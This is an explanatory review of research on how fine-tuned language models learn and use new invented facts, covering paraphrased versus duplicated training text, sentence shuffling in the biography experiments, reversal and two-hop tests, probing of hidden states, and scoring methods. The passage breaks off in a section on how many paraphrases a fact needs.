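# How paraphrased training text and written-out reasoning affect what fine-tuned language models learn from new facts

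## Learning a new fact by fine-tuning, and how it is tested

A large language model is a neural network that assigns, for any stretch of text, a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. What it has learned about the world is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. To add a fact to a finished model, such as the name of a newly elected mayor, developers can train it further on text that contains the fact, which changes the weights, or they can leave the weights alone and put the fact in the prompt each time it is needed. Training seems more lasting, but a model trained this way can sometimes recite the new sentence perfectly and do little else with the fact. What else it can do depends partly on how the training text words the fact and partly on whether the steps from the fact to an answer are ever written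 out.

### Training, prompting and written reasoning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build language models in stages. In pre-training, a model processes an enormous body of text and becomes a "base model". Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. Both stages can train the model to predict the next token. At each position in a text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program computes a loss, −log P(actual next token | text so far), which is small when the actual token had a high probability. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

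Suppose a model is fine-tuned on an invented fact, "Ilsa Brenn is the mayor of Torvik." Before fine-tuning, when given "Ilsa Brenn is the mayor of", the model spreads its probability over thousands of place names and gives Torvik almost none. After enough passes over the sentence, it gives Torvik nearly all of it. But the model never had to produce "Ilsa Brenn" after "Torvik", because her name comes first in the sentence, or draw a conclusion from the fact. If it can do either afterwards, it has generalised beyond what the loss directly trained it to do.

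The training data can be plain text or question-answer pairs. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) compares both with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and puts them in the prompt. It notes that training on question-answer pairs may raise scores because the model has adapted to the format of the answers, which is hard to distinguish from learning the facts.

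A duplicate is an identical copy of a training text, or another pass over the same text. A paraphrase rewords the fact without adding any inference from it ("Ilsa Brenn serves as mayor in Torvik"). Style variation restates the fact in different genres or formats, such as a news item about a budget vote, a dialogue, or a quiz question with its answer. Augmentation adds generated versions of the training texts to the training set, and inference augmentation adds text that states conclusions drawn from the original facts, or the steps to them. The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. "Torvik's mayor is Ilsa Brenn" adds no information, so it counts as a paraphrase, but it gives the model the word order that a reversal test should keep out of training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, kept name and description in their original order in every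 paraphrase.

In-context learning is the use of information or examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. The term goes back to early models that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says worked only as "intelligent autocomplete". A user showed them a few solved examples and then an unfinished one. To compare in-context learning with fine-tuning, researchers put the training documents in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, included all or a large part of the training set so that both methods started from the same information.

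A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In an example Lambert reproduces, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the written solution includes the step "2 cans of 3 tennis balls each is 6" before giving the answer, 11. Users once had to elicit such steps with worked examples, but since late 2024 developers have trained "reasoning models" to write them at length before every answer. The steps matter for facts as well as arithmetic because the model computes each new token from the text so far, including what it has already written. If it has learned a fact in training and writes it out, such as "Ilsa Brenn is the mayor of Torvik", that fact is then in the context as well as the weights. In latent reasoning, the model instead combines facts inside the network without writing the intermediate steps.

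### One fact, six tests

Suppose a researcher trains a model on the sentence about Ilsa Brenn and on a separate document containing "Torvik lies on Lake Orm." The researcher can then give the model progressively harder tests.

| Test | Prompt | Passing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | Ilsa Brenn is the mayor of … | Torvik |
| Reworded completion | Ilsa Brenn heads the municipal government in the town of … | Torvik |
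| Direct question | What public office does Ilsa Brenn hold, and where? | Mayor, in Torvik |
| Reverse question | Who is the mayor of Torvik? | Ilsa Brenn |
| Combination | On which lake does Ilsa Brenn's town lie? | Lake Orm |
| Action | Draft a reply to this letter from Ilsa Brenn, who wants to close the main street on market day. | A letter that addresses her as mayor and goes to Torvik |

Published experiments mostly test some of these levels. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) distinguish three depths: memorising a sequence, carrying the fact over to a paraphrase, and composing facts from several sentences. Lampinen and colleagues test rephrasings, then reversals, then syllogisms, and finally categories about which the training text gives a single fact.

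A model that can recite a training text has stored its exact wording in its weights. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) test for this in *FictionalQA* by splitting a training text in two and checking whether the model continues the first part with the exact second part. They call this verbatim memorisation. A model could also pass this test on gibberish, so passing is no evidence that it has learned a fact in a usable form.

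With a reworded completion, the link between "Ilsa Brenn" and "Torvik" has to survive a change in the words between them. It may still be a bare association. If the name occurs in the training text only alongside Torvik, a model might answer "Torvik" to anything about her, including where she was born. (Asking where she was born is a cheap way to find out.)

Extraction means answering a direct question in words that were not in the training text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the term factual memorisation for a model's ability to answer questions about something it has seen only in documents. If the model answers correctly, it can retrieve the fact from a different kind of prompt than the text it was trained on. A failure is harder to interpret, because a base model that has not been trained to answer questions may respond with more questions.

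The reverse question requires no new information, because a town has only one mayor, so "A is B" entails "B is A". Failing to answer it after training in one order is called the reversal curse. A correct answer shows that the model can reverse the fact only if the training set never gave the two names in the other order and offered no indirect route to the answer. Suppose other documents state that Torvik's mayor lives in Mill House and that Mill House belongs to Ilsa Brenn. A model can then get from Torvik to Ilsa Brenn in two forward steps, without reversing anything. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) distinguishes "strict" reversals, where no such path exists, from non-strict ones.

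The combination test is a two-hop question, whose answer requires two facts joined by a middle item, Torvik, that the question doesn't name. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) builds such questions from triplets of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace, and also tests each fact separately. These one-hop questions show whether a model that fails the two-hop question had learned the individual facts. A correct two-hop answer shows that the model combined the facts only if they appeared in separate documents and "Lake Orm" never appeared near "Ilsa Brenn". Combining facts also differs from answering several questions at once. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) sorts its questions into three tiers, and the middle tier puts two to four sub-questions in one prompt. Each sub-question needs its own lookup, but no lookup depends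 on the result of another. Inference from combined facts is a separate, harder tier.

Acting on a fact means using it in a task whose prompt gives no reminder of it. In the chatbot experiments of *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), the training text states that a fictitious company, Latent AI, makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and elsewhere that Pangolin answers in German. The test prompt asks how Latent's AI would respond to "What's the weather like today?", and the model passes if it replies in German. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) plants the false claim that bakers commonly bake cakes at 450 °F, then asks for smart-oven code, safety rules for commercial bakeries, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Passing shows that the fact affects the model's behaviour, unless the model guessed. For example, if a prompt names someone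 who wants to close a main street, a model that has never seen the name might still write to "the mayor", because such people are often officials. Only a comparison with the same model before fine-tuning would expose the guess. A model can also fail because it lacks other knowledge that the task requires. Another of the fictitious chatbots answers with a country's international calling code, and a model that never learned Zimbabwe's code will fail that test even if it has learned the chatbot's description well.

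This ordering of the tests is therefore rough. The levels differ in several ways at once, and a small change to the prompt can move a test from one level to another. For example, if the letter came unsigned from Torvik's town hall and the model had to supply the mayor's name, the action test would also require reversal.

### Out-of-context reasoning

The harder tests call on out-of-context reasoning, the ability to use facts learned in training that the prompt neither states nor clearly points to. Berglund and colleagues say a model reasons out of context when a training document *d* influences its output on a prompt *x*, and seeing the connection between the two takes a sophisticated understanding of both. This definition covers the letter and the Pangolin test that gives only the company's name, but not recitation, where the prompt repeats the document. Other cases fit it to varying degrees.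 For example, their easier "one-hop" tests name the chatbot but don't say what it does. Their version also rules out a chain of thought at test time, because a model that can write before answering can recall the facts in writing and then reason about them in context.

### What "explicit" and "implicit" can mean

Researchers attach these words to three things that vary independently.

The training text may state a fact or only imply it. For example, "Ilsa Brenn is the mayor of a lakeside town" follows from the two training sentences, but neither states it. Chaudhry and colleagues call success on such implied facts "latent generalization". Inference augmentation is meant to make these facts explicit before training.

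Answers in the training data can also differ in whether they show their steps. Balesni and colleagues include both kinds. For a question asking where Russ's spouse was born, one training answer is "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing", and the other is just "Showing".

The last is whether the model writes out its reasoning steps when tested. The same question can come with an instruction to answer step by step or to answer directly, with no other text. In the title of Balesni and colleagues' paper, "latent" refers to reasoning without written steps, which differs from its meaning in "latent generalization".

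All eight combinations are possible. For example, a trainer can leave a conclusion implicit in the text, train on bare answers, and let the model write out reasoning of any length at test time. So evidence that written reasoning helps at test time is not evidence that worked steps in the training data help, and neither bears directly on whether the training text should spell out conclusions.

### Why the facts are invented

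None of these tests could isolate what a model learned from fine-tuning if they used the real mayor of a real city. Pre-training text probably contains that fact in both orders, in many styles and next to the name of the local river, so the model could pass any of the tests using what it learned then. Kirchenbauer and colleagues add that it is very difficult to count how often a fact occurs in training data. If the fact is invented, the model has not seen it before fine-tuning, and the experimenter controls every appearance of it.

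Researchers invent new facts in several ways. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a model write news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts about events that never happened. Lampinen and colleagues kept the structure of a real hierarchy of animals and objects but replaced its nouns, adjectives and verbs with nonsense words, so that "dogs are a type of mammal" became "gruds are a type of abmes".

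A model can still guess some answers about invented facts. For example, "Torvik" sounds Scandinavian, so a question about its climate would be easy to guess. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore ask a strong model each question with and without the source document, and for their multiple-choice tests they keep only the questions it could not answer without the document. Lampinen and colleagues run the test on the model before fine-tuning, when it should score no better than chance.

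The method has drawbacks. Balesni and colleagues warn of spurious successes, which come from memorised answers and shortcuts, but also of spurious failures, which come from artificial set-ups very different from how developers train leading models. A model learning the made-up mayor of a made-up town has no existing answer to replace, whereas one learning the false baking temperature has to replace the true one, so results for one kind of fact may not carry over to the other.

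### How scoring works

Exact match compares the model's answer with a reference answer. Berglund and colleagues, in *The Reversal Curse*, generate answers at temperature zero, so the model always picks the most probable next token. Chaudhry and colleagues sample at temperature 1.0, where answers vary between attempts, and report results for single and repeated attempts. A correct answer can fail because of its wording. For example, "Mayor Brenn" fails if the only reference is "Ilsa Brenn". Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) observe in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* that the completeness of the list of accepted answers limits how accurate the score can be.

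Likelihood scoring tests a model without having it generate text. The researcher supplies the options *a*₁ to *a*ₘ for a question *q*, computes log P(*a*ᵢ | *q*) for each, often adjusted for length, and takes the option with the highest score as the model's choice. With four options, random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. This test is easier than exact match, since "Ilsa Brenn" only has to be more probable than three other options, not every other possible continuation. The difficulty depends heavily on the wrong options. Lampinen and colleagues choose ones that are true of something else in the dataset. For a question about the mayor of an invented town, these would be the mayors of three other invented towns, so recognising a mayor's name is not enough. Wording also affects the score, because the model assigns a probability to a particular string. Janeiro and colleagues propose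 scoring several paraphrases of each option and keeping the best score for each option.

Neither method suits an open-ended task such as the letter. Slocum and colleagues have a second model judge whether a response better fits the planted claim or the true one, and they skip ambiguous responses.

The third measure is the loss on the correct answer, which is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose an experiment uses 20 invented towns, each with its own mayor. Before training, the model might give "Ilsa Brenn" a probability of one in a million as the answer to "Who is the mayor of Torvik?", a loss of 13.8 in natural logarithms. If the model learns only that the answer is always one of 20 names, the probability rises to 1 in 20 and the loss drops to 3.0, even though the model hasn't learned which mayor belongs to which town. Balesni and colleagues therefore also compute the loss on shuffled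 answers, in which each question is paired with the answer to a different question. In this example, that loss would also be 3.0. If the model instead gave the right name a probability of 0.2 and split the rest evenly, the loss would be 1.6 on true answers and about 3.2 on wrong names. Such a gap can reveal partial learning that exact match misses. For example, a model that gives the right name a probability of 20 per cent and one wrong name 30 per cent gets the question wrong every time at temperature zero.

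## Text that is memorised but cannot be used

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on invented biographies until the models predicted almost every fact in the text correctly. The models then correctly answered fewer than one in ten questions about the same people. When the biographies were varied, the score rose above 96 per cent, and changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing the words. This experiment, first released in 2023 and revised in 2024, is largely the source of the idea that a fact needs varied training text before a model can use it.

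### The biography experiment

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. The employer determines the last attribute, and a program drew the others independently at random. The program then wrote one sentence per attribute, always in the same order, each from a stock of about 50 templates. For example, one biography says that Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied at MIT, took a degree in communications and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. The name appears only in the first sentence, and the others begin with a pronoun. A Llama model wrote a second, more natural set of biographies from the same attributes.

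Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models in two stages. In the first, the models started from random weights and trained only on biographies of all 100,000 people. Allen-Zhu and Li call this stage pre-training, but it is when the models learned the new facts. In the second, they fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"). This taught the models to answer questions but gave them no information about the other half. The researchers then tested the models on the same kinds of question about those other 50,000 people, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole attribute was right.

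These answers measure extraction. To measure memorisation, the researcher gives the model a biography up to the point where an attribute begins and checks whether the model predicts the attribute's first token.

In the basic version, each person had a single biography, and a model with 124 million parameters (essentially its weights) was trained on it about 540 times. Memorisation was above 99 per cent, but extraction averaged 9.7 per cent. The models could handle the question format, since full fine-tuning brought them to near-perfect answers on the half of the people it covered. A larger model, with 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes over the text, failed in the same way. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried many settings of LoRA, which freezes the trained weights and learns a small correction to them. It barely helped, so it is unlikely that the models had simply forgotten the biographies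 during fine-tuning.

The 9.7 per cent average overstates how well the models did on most attributes, because it includes 33 per cent accuracy on birth dates. Accuracy on the other five attributes averaged about 5 per cent, and some of this required no knowledge of the person, since always answering "New York" for the employer's city is right 13.7 per cent of the time. Birth date did better because its sentence always came first, so the models learned to predict it from the person's name alone. Every other attribute came after at least one more fact about the person.

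### Changing the words and changing the order

Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies but kept the model and the number of training steps the same. A model given five biographies per person therefore trained on each one about a fifth as often, so any gain came from variety rather than extra exposure.

| Biographies per person | Wording | Order of the sentences | Held-out questions answered |
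|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One version | Same for everyone | 9.7% |
| 1 | One version | Shuffled once for each person | 4.4% |
| 5 | Five versions | Same for everyone | about 41% |
| 5 | One version | Five random orders | 70% |
| 5 | Five versions | Shuffled | 96.6% |

Only the five versions in a fixed order isolate the effect of paraphrase. Shuffling keeps every sentence's wording and changes only the text before it, yet training on five shuffles of one text worked considerably better than training on five rewordings. Combining shuffling and rewording worked far better than either alone.

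Shuffling the sentences of each biography only once made the facts harder to extract. The sentence order then differs between people, but each person still has one fixed text, and in most biographies the birth date no longer follows the name. Adding French translations of the English text raised accuracy to about 40 per cent, though Allen-Zhu and Li mention this only in a note and give no details. Repeating the full name in every sentence also made the facts easier to extract.

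Later work also found that sentence order matters. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model on similar biographies and tested it on sentence templates it had never seen used for that person. They found that random ordering was crucial and some variety of wording was necessary. Their biographies repeat the name in every sentence, so a fixed order evidently does harm even when the name is close by.

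Variety can slow learning at first. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) embedded 100 pairs of symbols in sequences from ten artificial templates and tested whether a tiny model could complete a pair in a template where it had never appeared. With some kinds of template, pairs that had appeared in too few templates during training never transferred to new ones, however long training ran. Performance on pairs that had appeared in many templates improved more slowly at first but later overtook performance on the others. A short training run could therefore make varied text look less effective than it is.

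A model that can retrieve a fact may still be unable to do much with it. In a companion *Physics of Language Models* paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report that models good at retrieval do poorly at even simple classification of what they retrieve.

### Reading the facts off the network

Allen-Zhu and Li examined the trained models' hidden states to find out why variation helps. A hidden state is a list of numbers that a model computes at each token of a text and uses to predict the next token. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from hidden states. If a simple probe can recover a person's employer from the hidden state at a given token, that information is available to the model at that point in a fairly direct form.

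The researchers tested how early in a biography each attribute became readable. They froze the trained model, gave it a biography, and marked six positions, each just before one of the attributes (for example, after "She developed her career at"). At each position they trained a linear classifier, together with a very small adjustment to the model's input layer, to name each of the six attributes, which makes 36 tasks.

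In models trained on one unvaried biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2 per cent of the time at the earlier positions, barely above the 1.5 per cent expected from guessing, and nearly 100 per cent of the time right before the company's name. In models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe identified all six attributes almost perfectly at the first position, where the text so far included the person's name but none of the attributes.

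Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the first kind of model had learned the wrong connection. In effect it had stored "born on October 2, 1996 and studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta" instead of "Anya Briar Forger works at Meta". The wrong connection predicts the training text just as well. The data has 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, which makes more than 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so date and city together almost always identify one person. By the time the model reaches the employer, it no longer needs the name. The chosen templates are a further clue, because each person has a single biography whose templates never change. A question about Anya Briar Forger's employer contains her name but none of these other clues, so it gives the model nothing it can use to find the answer.

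This would also explain why the effects of the two kinds of variation add up. Rewording alone leaves the same facts before each attribute, and shuffling alone leaves the same phrasing, so in both cases the model still has a consistent clue besides the name. Combining them leaves the name as the only consistent clue.

The intermediate cases fit reasonably well. At the first position, the probe could read the birth city 5.9 per cent of the time after training on one biography, 44.6 per cent after five rewordings in fixed order, 58 per cent after five shuffles of one wording, and about 100 per cent with both rewording and shuffling. A single shuffle gave 19.2 per cent, but this is not real progress, because the shuffle happens to put the birth city first in one biography out of six, and the probe then reads it just before it appears. Those cases plus guesses on the rest come to about 19 per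 cent.

In a second probe, the model received only a person's full name, without the biography, and the classifier had to predict the person's attributes from the hidden state at the end of the name. Across the training sets, the probe's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions after fine-tuning. When the probe could not recover an attribute from the name, fine-tuning on questions did not enable the model to give it in answers.

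Allen-Zhu and Li controlled the training text, so the evidence that variation causes better extraction is very direct. The claim that variation works by attaching facts to names is an inference from two scores that rise and fall together, and a linear probe could miss knowledge that the network stores in a more complicated form.

### Attributes that always come in pairs

If a model learns to recall each fact from whatever reliably comes before it, then recall of a fact that always follows the same thing should still depend on that thing, even when the text varies in every other way. This prediction does not follow from the simpler idea that variety is good.

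Allen-Zhu and Li built a set of biographies to check this. They grouped each biography's six sentences into three pairs: birth date before birth city, university before field of study, and employer before the employer's city. The pairs appeared in random order with varied wording, but the order within each pair never changed. They then probed for the second attribute in each pair at positions where different sets of the other attributes had already appeared.

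The probe read the birth city much more accurately once the birth date had appeared in the text, and the same pattern held for the other two pairs. This is expected for the employer's city, which the employer determines. But the program had drawn birth date and birth city independently, so the date could help predict the city only by identifying the person, which the name already does. More biographies per person weakened this effect but did not remove it.

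Allen-Zhu and Li found the same problem, with different facts, in a variant of the network that does not read only from left to right but fills in masked words using the text on both sides, like the older model BERT. It did well on birth dates and fields of study but poorly on birth cities, universities and companies. Their explanation is that words such as "Bellevue" and "WA" predict each other so well that the model links them to each other and not to the person. The day, month and year in a date are unrelated, so the name is the best available clue.

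### Help from questions and from better-documented people

Adding questions to the first stage of training can also help, even when the biographies are not varied. Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people in that stage, alongside everyone's biographies, and the models correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half. Each person had only one biography, in one fixed order. With the Llama-written biographies, the figure was 77.7 per cent.

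The order in which the models improved suggests how this worked. They first learned the answers to the training questions, then the matching biographies. They caught up later on the biographies of people without training questions, and then on the held-out questions about those people. A question puts a name next to a single attribute, with no other facts in between, so it trains the model to link the two directly, which a fixed biography does not require. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for the test. It also took many questions, which made up four-fifths of the training text, and a larger share worked better than a smaller one.

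A second format can support the first, but it can also compete with it when a model has little spare capacity. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained models of 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people, a number chosen to strain the models' capacity. Models trained on biographies alone recalled 83.8 per cent of the facts in biography form. When the training text also presented the same facts as questions and answers, the models answered the questions almost perfectly, but recall in biography form fell to 18.8 per cent. The models had apparently stored the facts twice, and the easier format had left too little capacity for the other. This doesn't contradict the 86.6 per cent, because all of Howe and Wingate's test people had questions in the training set.

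Adding reworded biographies of other people can make memorised facts about a person usable without changing that person's own text. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original people still had one shuffled biography each. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities only, the models answered 86.8 per cent of the questions about the original people, up from 4.4 per cent. On the Llama-written biographies, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent. Probing showed that the original people's attributes had become readable much closer to their names.

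Zucchet and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Early in training, their model learned which answers are common. It then made no progress for a long time while it learned to attend to the name when predicting an attribute. When they gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, this plateau disappeared. People who appear often help the model form these patterns sooner, and the patterns then work for everyone else too.

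*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) derives a related effect mathematically for a much simplified network. In this analysis, the network stores a fact together with the phrase that expressed it, such as "was born in" or "hails from". Fine-tuning on a question about a fact connects the question format to the phrases that expressed that fact in earlier training. If there are *R* possible phrases, and fine-tuning covers *N* facts that each appeared in *K* phrases, the network can fail to retrieve facts when *N* × *K* is not large compared with *R*, because some phrases remain unconnected. Once enough phrases are connected, the network can also retrieve a rare fact that appeared in only one of them.

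This explanation fits the celebrities well, but it can't account for the original failure. In that experiment, the models failed even though fine-tuning covered 50,000 people and the biographies used only about 50 templates per attribute, which gave every phrase ample coverage. The failure seems to depend on the other facts that come between the name and the answer, and Xu and Chen's sentences have none because each contains only one fact.

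### From small models to large ones

The experiment used small models and biographies far more regular than ordinary prose. Every person had the same six attributes in the same order, which made the shortcut through the preceding sentence unusually reliable. Neither limitation seems to invalidate the result. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results in follow-up work with a billion parameters and 20 million people, and the less uniform biographies written by Llama showed the same pattern.

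Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch, which is a more serious limit for anyone who wants to add facts to a finished model. Their models had no earlier training on text about other people. A large pre-trained model has been trained on text about many people, some of them described in many different versions, and the celebrity result suggests that this should make a single plain text about a new person easier to use, though it is hard to say how much easier. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in Wikipedia and books instead of celebrity biographies, the models got better at English but still struggled to answer questions about the invented people, so the helpful text may have to resemble the new text fairly closely.

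The best evidence that memorised text can sometimes be used comes from pre-trained models. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a model memorise pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token, with a different token for each kind of relation, such as a person and that person's mother. After 20 passes, the model answered 36 per cent of ordinary prompts correctly. They then fine-tuned it for a single pass on 50 of the 100 facts for each relation, using one natural wording, and accuracy rose to 76 per cent. Accuracy improved in all eight models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. More repetition before fine-tuning also helped. In one set of facts, the model could already recite everything after six passes, and the same fine-tuning then gave 89 per cent accuracy on new wordings, compared with 98 per cent after ten passes.

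So a model can learn a fact from identical copies and still use it later. But Wu and colleagues' set-up differs from the biography set-up in two ways. Their models were already trained, and their strings consist of a name, a token and an answer, with no birthday or university in between that could substitute for the name. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Judging by the probing evidence, the second probably matters a good deal. Documents that someone might want to train into a model, such as news reports or company profiles, are typically more like the biographies than like Wu and colleagues' strings.

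Large models show a broadly similar gap on real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95 to 98 per cent of them when given the original passage up to the fact, but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when asked in other ways and answering without reasoning first. To recall a fact, a model had to answer two direct and two reverse questions about it, which is a stricter standard than extraction. The reverse questions were harder.

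## Repeating a text versus paraphrasing it

Paraphrases also help when a model learns a new fact through fine-tuning, though the gain is smaller and less consistent than in the biography experiments. The most direct evidence comes from *Taken out of context*, in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots and tested whether it could behave like them. The model almost always failed after training on 300 identical copies of each description, but passed 17 per cent of the tests after training on 300 paraphrases instead.

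### Copies and paraphrases of a description

The experiments use seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Kakapo picks the name out of a text, Narwhal labels a text as positive or negative, and Quokka responds to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The training text describes these tasks but contains no examples of any of the seven chatbots doing them. Each test prompt names a chatbot and gives it an input, and the model passes if it replies as that chatbot would. Berglund and colleagues ran 100 inputs per chatbot and averaged the scores over the seven tasks.

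In Experiment 1a, the training set contained 300 copies of a single sentence describing each chatbot. The researchers trained the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) for up to five passes, or 1,500 exposures to each sentence. It did better after one pass than after five, and scored at most 6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attribute this difference to noise in the automatic marking of one task, so the copies may not have helped at all.

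Experiment 1b replaced the copies with paraphrases. The researchers wrote five versions of each description by hand, then asked ChatGPT for more, 30 at a time, until they had 300. For example, "The Pangolin AI replies in German" became "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". GPT-3 scored 17 per cent after a single pass over these. The new sentences varied in style and sometimes added irrelevant details, so not all were strict paraphrases. The researchers checked by hand that none included an example of the task.

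Another set of runs kept the number of documents fixed and varied only how many of them were copies. These runs also included examples of other chatbots at work, which is why the last score is higher than 17 per cent.

| Copies per chatbot | Paraphrases per chatbot | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | about 0% |
| 270 | 30 | significantly above the 2% baseline |
| 0 | 300 | about 37% |

In every row, the model is trained on 300 texts about Pangolin, so too little exposure to the fact does not explain why the exact copies failed. Replacing 30 of the copies with paraphrases produced a measurable effect, even with the other 270 still in the training data.

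Paraphrasing probably helps because the model soon learns little from exact copies. Once the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the loss on that token is only 0.01, and another copy barely changes the weights. In a new wording, the same model might give a token a probability of 0.1, which is a loss of 2.3. The different wordings have the link between Pangolin and German in common, so the updates keep strengthening that link. Berglund and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave the question of why paraphrasing helps to future work.

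### Why examples of other chatbots were not enough

The added examples, which Berglund and colleagues call demonstrations, came from three further chatbots. The training set also described these three and included 50 demonstrations of each. In one, a user greets a French-speaking chatbot, which first writes a thought about needing to respond in French and then does so. The researchers hoped the model would learn from the demonstrations that a chatbot's description predicts its behaviour, and would apply this to the seven chatbots without demonstrations.

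The demonstrations raised the score from 17 to about 37 per cent when the model was trained on 300 paraphrases of each description, but did not raise it above the baseline with 300 copies. This makes sense if the model has to both recall what it learned about Pangolin when it sees the name in an unfamiliar prompt and treat that information as an instruction. A French reply from another chatbot can help with the second step but contains no information about Pangolin. If training on copies left the model able to recall the description only in its original context, learning to treat descriptions as instructions would not have helped. The model could also learn to imitate the French-speaking chatbot directly from the 50 demonstrations, without connecting them to any description.

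Accuracy varied widely between tasks. With both paraphrases and demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model gave Quokka's fixed reply every time, the right antonym in 70 per cent of cases and the right calling code in 60 per cent. It scored about 10 per cent on names and on sentiment, and it never replied in German or gave a deliberately wrong answer. Quokka is an easy case because its description contains the whole reply. A perfect score on one of the seven tasks adds 14 percentage points to the average, so the 17 per cent average from paraphrases alone could come mostly from Quokka.

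The wording of the test prompt affected scores about as much as the task did. The same model's average score ranged from 5 to 42 per cent across seven prompt formats. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single score. Larger models did better in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA families, and on a separate set of tasks. Mixing in ordinary web text until it made up 80 per cent of the training data lowered scores only modestly.

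### Reciting a description and acting on it

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the models could state what each chatbot does. They used 50 prompts that had not appeared in training and looked for keywords in the answers. With enough training data, even the smallest models reached the best possible score, but they improved much less at acting on the descriptions.

Reciting the description is closer to what the model was trained to do than acting on it. "German" appears near "Pangolin" in every description, so the model was trained to predict one from the other in hundreds of contexts. It was never trained on the name followed by a German sentence about the weather. To write one, it must recall the description without being asked for it, infer that the description applies to its reply, and then carry out the task.

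Some failures come from limited skill at the task rather than from failing to recall the new fact. When the prompt included the task description, so that the models had nothing to recall, the smaller models still performed worse than the larger ones. But all the models did better with the description in the prompt than when they had to recall it from training. Greater skill at the tasks did not close this gap, which was wider for the 175-billion-parameter model than for the 6.7-billion-parameter one.

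In Experiment 1c, the two-hop version, the prompt identified the chatbot only by an alias, such as Latent's assistant or the one with a "64k context window". Another 200 varied documents per chatbot linked its name to its aliases. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters scored highest, at 9 per cent.

Most of the success in this version came from one task. With one prompt format, the GPT-3 models replied in German to most of Pangolin's inputs, while scores on the other tasks were close to zero. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain the German replies, since nothing in the prompt mentions German. The argument would be stronger with a count of German replies under the other chatbots' aliases, because a model that had merely learned to answer such prompts in German would also pass the test. Oddly, the largest GPT-3 model never replied in German in the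 easier test, though that test used a different prompt format.

### Unfamiliar tasks

GPT-3 had seen all these tasks in pre-training, so the descriptions only had to point to skills it already had. A researcher outside the team later repeated the experiment with a successor model, davinci-002, and added six tasks that are not standard exercises for language models, with 300 paraphrases for each. One chatbot names the month of a holiday, another replies to any number with a much larger one, and a third gives the colour of a fruit. The model did better than chance on the holiday and number tasks, but an apparent gain on a task about cryptocurrency prices was spurious. A smaller model did no better than chance. A model can therefore act on a description of an unfamiliar task, but this is clearly harder.

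The same researcher found that many replies counted as correct had first restated the task, for example by writing the words "calling code" before the number. This works like a short chain of thought, which the test was meant to rule out. Berglund and colleagues had checked ten replies per task for such restatements and found none. Counting only direct answers cut the score from 34 to 17 per cent, but adding a few worked examples to the prompt to show the expected format brought it back to about its earlier level. At least some of the failures under strict marking therefore happened because the model didn't guess the format.

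### How many paraphrases a fact needs

Later work suggests that far fewer than 300 paraphrases per fact can be enough. In *Knowledge-Instruct*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025) invented 23 companies, each with an overview, a product catalogue and a quarterly financial report, and wrote 690 open-ended questions about them. Their method uses a language model to break the documents into single facts, state the relevant company or product in each fact, and remove duplicates. It then paraphrases each fact and uses every version as the answer to a request such as "Tell me a fact about [company]."

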